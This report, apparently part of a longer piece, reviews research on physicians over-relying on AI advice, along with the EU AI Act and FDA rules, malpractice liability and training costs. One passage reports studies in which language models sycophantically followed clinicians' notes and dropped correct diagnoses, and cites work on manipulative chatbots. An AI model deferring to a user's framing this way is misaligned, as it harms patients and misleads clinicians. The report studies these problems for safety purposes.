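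Another option is to make people form their own view before they see the tool's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar measures on 199 members of the public. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals with a healthier one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals.

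Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting an answer. The three measures did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing measures | No AI |
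|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct over all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing measures reduced over-reliance, but only about half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer, and the rest made a different mistake. A hospital would face the same problem if its safeguards led physicians to reject wrong advice on cases they could not solve themselves.

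Forcing helped when the suggestion was wrong but hardly changed the overall score, which implies that accuracy with right suggestions fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, the same measures would lower overall accuracy by about four points with an AI that was wrong in only one of every 20 cases.

Studies of clinicians support the same conclusion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) examined how the order of work affects decisions in clinical imaging. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that asking people for a provisional decision can make them less likely to accept AI advice, whether it is right or wrong.

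Mastrianni's own experiment suggests how large both effects could be. Thirty-five clinicians listened to descriptions of injured children and decided under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, an AI recommendation appeared at the end, after most of the clinicians had already chosen an answer. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who had chosen correctly switched to the wrong answer in only 2 of 31 decisions, but when it was right, those who had chosen wrongly corrected themselves in only 15 of 66. No group saw the recommendation first, so the clinicians might have changed their answers just as rarely in any order.

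A form that asks physicians to classify an image should also ask what they intend to do. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when the AI's risk estimate was wrong, radiology residents chose the wrong treatment plan in 19.4 percent of the breast imaging cases they had classified correctly. A form that asked only for the classification would have missed these errors.

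A physician using a language model should also keep her answer to herself at first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models, with and without a clinician's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also told three models that the clinician was uncertain, which restored the lost accuracy.

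*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes that the clinician and the model each record a judgment before seeing the other's, but nobody has tested this. It might work no better than asking the model first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model's analysis first did better on the decisions that matter most to patients, though the model was usually right.

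### Pauses, confidence figures and accountability

A forced pause is easy to build, but it does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

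Pauses also take a lot of time. A 30-second wait for each of 20 outputs a day adds up to about 37 hours a year, compared with five hours for two simulator sessions of two and a half hours. A hospital could save most of that time by using pauses only for risky decisions, such as starting an anticoagulant. Users may still resent the pauses. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Ophthalmologists in Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues' *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) objected to safeguards that added steps to their work, such as having to justify certain decisions.

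**Displaying uncertainty** takes almost no time. In Buçinca's experiment, some participants saw the AI's confidence when it was low, but they did no better than those who saw only its explanation. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Beyond Recommendations*, citing several studies in which a confidence figure improved appropriate reliance. They add that the figure has to be well calibrated, so that advice given with 80 percent confidence is right about 80 percent of the time. Many models fall short of this, and a high confidence figure on wrong advice gives the physician another reason to believe it.

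Explanations have a similar weakness. The heat maps in Jabbour's chest X-ray experiment did not protect clinicians from biased advice. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Developers could therefore make answers easier to check, for example by having the software open the ECG tracing next to its reading, with the relevant heartbeats marked.

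Making pilots **accountable** for their performance had no significant effect in Mosier's 1998 experiment. In a hospital, it could increase over-reliance. Some clinicians in Mastrianni's study worried that ignoring an AI recommendation could have legal consequences. A physician who has to explain herself only when she disagrees with the software has an incentive to agree with it. It would be fairer to ask for reasons in a sample of all cases, including those where she followed the advice.

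### Support without a recommendation

All of these measures try to make people more careful with a machine's answer. The software could instead help people gather and organise information, and let them reach the answer themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator.

The pilots had to choose another airport when something went wrong. One version of the software recommended up to three airports. A second gave no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third marked problems during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency. A fourth only listed the information, without AI. Eight pilots used each version.

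In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport while the pilots were on their way there. Hanover was the obvious alternative and the software's first recommendation, but many other flights bound for Hamburg would try to divert there too. The software did not take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in its table.

| Software | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
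|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Marked problems only | 4 of 8 |
| Marked problems, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The recommendations made pilots significantly more likely to overlook the traffic than they were with no AI. It is less clear that the other versions were safer than recommendations alone, because a difference as large as six pilots versus three would arise by chance about one time in three (Fisher's exact test).

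The software also influenced the pilots by marking problems. It showed slightly wet runways in red at several good alternative airports, including Berlin. Pilots knew the runways were safe, but many found the red hard to ignore, and one said it made him look more closely at Hanover. Software that only selects or highlights information can still steer people towards a wrong decision.

Doing more of the thinking themselves did not slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, those who saw only the marked problems decided 99 seconds faster than those without AI. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these pilots had already been thinking about nearby airports before the failure. However, each pilot flew alone, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic.

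Medical software could work in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that directs pathologists to suspicious areas of an image without indicating whether they contain a tumour. They also describe a proposed sepsis tool that suggests which laboratory tests would be most informative. The pathology system could still cause omission errors if it failed to mark a tumour and the pathologist did not look outside the marked areas.

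Leaving out the recommendation may also mean losing its benefits. In Mastrianni's experiment, clinicians were more likely to be right with both an AI summary of the patient's condition and a recommendation than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With only the summary, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two kinds of support was also not significant, so the experiment does not show whether the recommendation was necessary. Neither kind slowed the clinicians down.

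### How the options compare with failure exposure

In the Berlin experiments, people followed a wrong diagnosis because they had not checked it fully, had looked at the evidence without taking it in, or had seen the contradiction and discounted it. The table matches each measure to these causes. The matches are inferred from how the measures work, because none of the experiments in this section recorded which cause applied. The yearly times are based on 20 outputs a day.

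| Measure | Route it mainly addresses | Time | Acceptance of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure exposure | Incomplete checks, and the other two if the debrief covers them | About 5 hours a year | Not known |
| Accuracy cue | Incomplete checks, if the cue is right | Seconds, plus a proper check after a red light | Not known, but false red lights could lower it |
| Own judgment first | Incomplete checks and looking without taking in | About 18 hours a year at 15 seconds each | Probably lower |
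| Accountability | Incomplete checks | Depends on the paperwork | Could rise or fall, depending on the rule |
| Uncertainty display | Incomplete checks | Seconds | Depends on calibration |
| Forced pause | Incomplete checks | About 37 hours a year at 30 seconds each | Possibly lower |
| Support without a recommendation | All three, because there is no answer to follow | No extra time in two experiments | Does not apply, but the benefit of right advice is lost |

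Few of these measures would help someone who notices a contradiction and defers to the machine anyway, as the nurse at the dispensing cabinet did. A pause would have given her more time to look at the contradiction, but she had already noticed it. Writing down their own judgment first might help some physicians in her position, because they would have to change their written answer to accept the machine's.

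Traffic lights, confidence figures and pauses do less to prevent omission errors, because they accompany advice and don't appear when the software fails to raise an alert. Practice with missed alarms, which helped the students in Bahner's experiment, is better suited to this problem. A fixed routine could also help, such as assessing every patient at set times whether or not an alert has sounded.

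### Combining training and design

Qazi's second trial is evidence for combining cues with training, because the cues helped physicians who were already trained. Under the trial's registration, participants needed at least ten hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating a model's output. The trial cannot show whether the cues would work for physicians who had never learned to do that.

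Physicians would also need to practise with the safeguard. If a hospital installed a traffic light, its simulator sessions should include wrong advice with a green light and right advice with a red one. A physician who had seen only accurate lights in training would learn to trust them, just as Bahner's students learned to trust diagnoses that had always been right.

A physician who records her own judgment before seeing the tool's advice regularly practises working without it, which may slow the loss of skill between training sessions. Once the true diagnosis is known, an instructor could also use her records to find cases where she abandoned a right answer or kept a wrong one after seeing the advice, and decide what she should practise next.

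Researchers could measure how much each part contributes by randomly assigning physicians to failure exposure, an accuracy cue, both or neither. They would need to test the physicians several months later, with advice that was nearly always right, and score responses to right and wrong advice separately. If the cue worked as well alone as with training, a hospital could use its simulator time for missed alerts, which the cue cannot help with.

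## Who could require physicians to train, and who is blamed for an error?

An aviation regulator can bar pilots from flying if they miss a simulator check, and competing airlines all bear the cost of the checks. Nobody has equivalent power over physicians. In the United States, state boards license them, specialty boards certify them, hospitals decide what they may do there, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of the software they use.

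Several of these bodies could require training. A state board licenses every physician in its state, but a psychiatrist and a radiologist with the same licence use very different software. A specialty board could concentrate on errors that matter in its field, such as cancers that a mammography tool misses. A hospital could withhold a physician's login until she has practised with the products it has installed. That would come closest to the way pilots train on one type of aircraft.

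No licensing board, specialty board or accrediting body appears to require physicians to train with failing AI. Two narrower precedents are Swiss Air Rescue's mandatory simulator programme for emergency physicians and the regular testing of graders in Britain's diabetic eye screening programme. In both cases, a single organisation is responsible for people doing a well-defined job.

### What European law requires

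The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, requires the company that provides a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess.

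Awareness is a modest goal that a manufacturer might be able to meet with a paragraph in the manual, and warnings alone did little for the students in Bahner's experiment. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but Article 14 has no such rule for a diagnosis.

Hospitals have a separate duty as "deployers", the Act's term for organisations that use AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in a version from before the July amendments, requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This is the closest that the EU and American rules described here come to a binding training requirement for physicians, but it doesn't specify a number of hours or a test, so a hospital could argue that an online course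 is enough.

A manufacturer could make the requirement more specific. Article 14 lets it identify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out, and Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use. Those instructions could include practice with the system's known errors. But a manufacturer has little reason to include such practice, because the training would make its product more expensive to adopt than a competitor's.

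The Act also has a general duty of AI literacy, which covers far more software. Organisations originally had to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now only take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any individual's level, as the comparison of old and new texts in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden especially on smaller ones.

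The literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately.

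The Commission could narrow the manufacturer's duty before it takes effect. By August 2027, it must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit some of the Act's requirements there, including those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26. A hospital might therefore still have to assign trained people to oversee a system even if the manufacturer no longer had to address automation bias under the Act.

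A general chatbot that nobody sells for medical use would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules for medical devices, even if physicians ask it for diagnoses, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says it is for. The literacy duty would still apply to a hospital whose staff used the chatbot at work.

### What the FDA's guidance covers

American law addresses the problem by defining which software counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation of the exemption on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The agency issued another version on 29 January, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

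Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work with ordinary medical information, and support a professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Software that reads mammograms or ECGs is therefore a device, while drug interaction alerts like those Lyell's students used can be exempt.

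The guidance discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion, including both commission and omission errors. It states that the bias increases when a decision is urgent because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the criterion. For example, the FDA intends to regulate a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but does not intend to enforce device rules against one that estimates a patient's future risk of such events from blood pressure, smoking and similar information.

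JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA's January revision removed automation bias and urgency from the third criterion, which tests whether software merely supports a clinician. Both factors still appear under the fourth criterion in the version of 29 January.

The FDA has relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with bad options. But a list shows the physician that there are alternatives, which she may be less likely to think of when the software offers one answer.

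The fourth criterion also depends on whether a physician can check the advice, so meeting it does not show that she will. Even opening the evidence is not always enough to catch an error, as some of the Berlin students showed. According to the guidance, developers may sometimes need to do usability testing. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and count how many clinicians catch them.

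None of this requires physicians to train. The guidance is not binding even on developers, and Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that it does not regulate clinical practice. A brief from AHRQ, the federal agency for healthcare quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output and questions whether people do this job consistently, but it is also only advice.

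| Rule | Who has to act | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | Yes, from August 2028 for medical devices | A system whose overseers can stay aware of automation bias |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Yes, from the same date | Oversight by competent, trained people |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Manufacturer and hospital | Yes, now | Measures to support AI literacy |
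| FDA guidance | Software developer | No | Advice that a clinician can review independently |
| AHRQ brief | Nobody in particular | No | Attention to over-reliance |

### Why a physician might agree against her own judgment

The physician who makes the final check is also an obvious person to blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, 2026) describes a study in which 282 people acted as mock jurors in a malpractice case. The patient was a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and had a CT scan to look for bleeding in the brain. An AI system flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding.

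Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the two versions of the case. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75 percent of participants found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care in the first version, compared with 53 percent in the second. If the groups were the same size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

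Fifty-three percent of the mock jurors found that the radiologist who read the scan twice had breached the standard of care, although AJMC (2026) reports that the jury found the standard had been met. Reading twice made the radiologist less likely to be blamed, but it was far from a reliable defence. The participants responded to a written case, while a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates.

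An earlier experiment by Bernstein and colleagues found that potential jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that information about the AI's accuracy reduced the blame. A jury that knows most of a system's flags are false can see why a radiologist might reasonably reject one.

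Both experiments concern a physician who disagrees with the software. The possible outcomes give her a reason to avoid that position:

| | Software is right | Software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agrees | The patient gets the right care | The patient may be harmed, but she can point to the advice |
| Physician disagrees | The patient may be harmed, and the record shows a warning | The patient gets the right care, and probably nobody notices |

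Suppose an AI flags 100 scans in which a radiologist sees no bleeding, and it is right about five. If she rejects every flag, she misses five bleeds, and there is a record that the software found each one. If she accepts every flag, she misses none. The other 95 patients have unnecessary follow-up tests, but few of them are likely to sue.

Accepting the flags is also better for patients if missing a bleed is more than 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary test, which is plausible. But physicians have the same legal incentive to agree with the software when doing so leads to a dangerous treatment, such as an anticoagulant for a patient whose ECG the software has misread. A physician could follow the software even when she knows it is probably wrong, so training her to spot errors would not be enough.

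The mock-jury result gives hospitals a legal reason to have physicians record their own reading before seeing the software's, although doing so can make physicians less willing to accept correct advice. Hospitals would need a reliable record that the physician's reading came first, and reading the case again with the software takes time. Measuring the software's error rate on the hospital's own patients might also help, since a physician could use the figure to decide whether to trust a flag and to defend her decision.

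### Who compensates the patient?

Agreeing with the software does not fully protect a physician either. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who uses an AI system for chest pain. She believes, correctly, that it is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76 percent probability to a condition that fits the patient's symptoms and recommends a treatment. The patient actually has a much less likely condition, for which that treatment is dangerous.

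Under ordinary negligence principles, the physician is at fault if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. But her department told her to use the system and trust it, and gave her little time. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system might feel to her like overruling a senior colleague who had advised her by telephone. They argue that a clinician who accepts obviously flawed advice can be negligent, but that over-reliance in circumstances like these usually is not negligent.

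In England, a patient harmed by an error could sue the hospital trust, which could be liable as the doctor's employer or directly for failing to provide a safe system of care. The patient could also sue the developer or manufacturer, but may struggle to show what went wrong inside the software.

Holm and colleagues favour **no-fault compensation**, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was negligent. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974, although between 1992 and 2005 patients had to show that a medical error had occurred. Patients there cannot sue for damages, but they can claim compensation for an injury that is not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment. A public body gathers the evidence and decides the claim. General taxation and a levy on workers fund the payments for treatment injuries.

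No-fault compensation would reduce the legal pressure to agree with software. Supporters also argue that clinicians report errors more readily under it, and those reports would help instructors write realistic simulator cases. But it can cost more because more patients qualify for compensation. New Zealand's 2005 reform increased both access and costs. Critics add that removing blame weakens the deterrent against careless treatment, and it could also weaken a hospital's financial motive to train its staff.

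### What the training would cost

Nobody appears to have published the cost of simulator training in which the AI fails. A rough estimate can start from two 2.5-hour sessions a year, or five hours per physician. That is less than a third of the 16 simulator hours a year implied by Europe's notional figure for pilots in full evidence-based programmes.

For a hospital with 500 physicians, this adds up to 2,500 hours of physicians' time a year. If each physician trains one-on-one with an instructor, the hospital needs another 2,500 hours of instructors' time, for a total of about three full-time jobs. At an assumed $150 an hour for physicians and instructors, this time costs $750,000, or $1,500 per physician, before the cost of writing cases and maintaining a copy of the software. If the physicians would otherwise have seen three patients an hour, the hospital also loses 7,500 appointments.

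Training four physicians at a time would cut the instructors' hours to 625 and the cost to about $470,000. But the main purpose of the debrief is to understand why each physician made a mistake, and that would be harder for an instructor watching four people.

Whether the training is worth its cost depends on how many more wrong outputs it leads physicians to reject and how many more correct outputs it leads them to reject. Nobody has measured either effect in practising physicians. Suppose a physician sees 4,400 software outputs a year and one in 200, or 22, is wrong. If training reduces the share of wrong outputs she follows from 50 to 40 percent, she avoids about two errors a year, at a cost of roughly $700 each. But if it also makes her reject one more correct output in every 2,000, she makes about two new errors and her total does not change.

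Hospitals would normally pay to train the physicians they employ, while self-employed physicians would lose income during the sessions. Malpractice insurers could contribute by lowering premiums, but they would first want evidence that training reduces claims. Manufacturers know their products best and could provide practice versions of their software with examples of its real errors, though they would have an interest in choosing errors that are easy to catch.

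A small practice would find all of this harder, because it has no simulator, no instructor and nobody to cover for an absent physician. A regional centre could run the sessions, or physicians could do most of the cases online. Without such help, a uniform requirement could be hardest on physicians who work alone, with no colleague nearby to question the software's advice.
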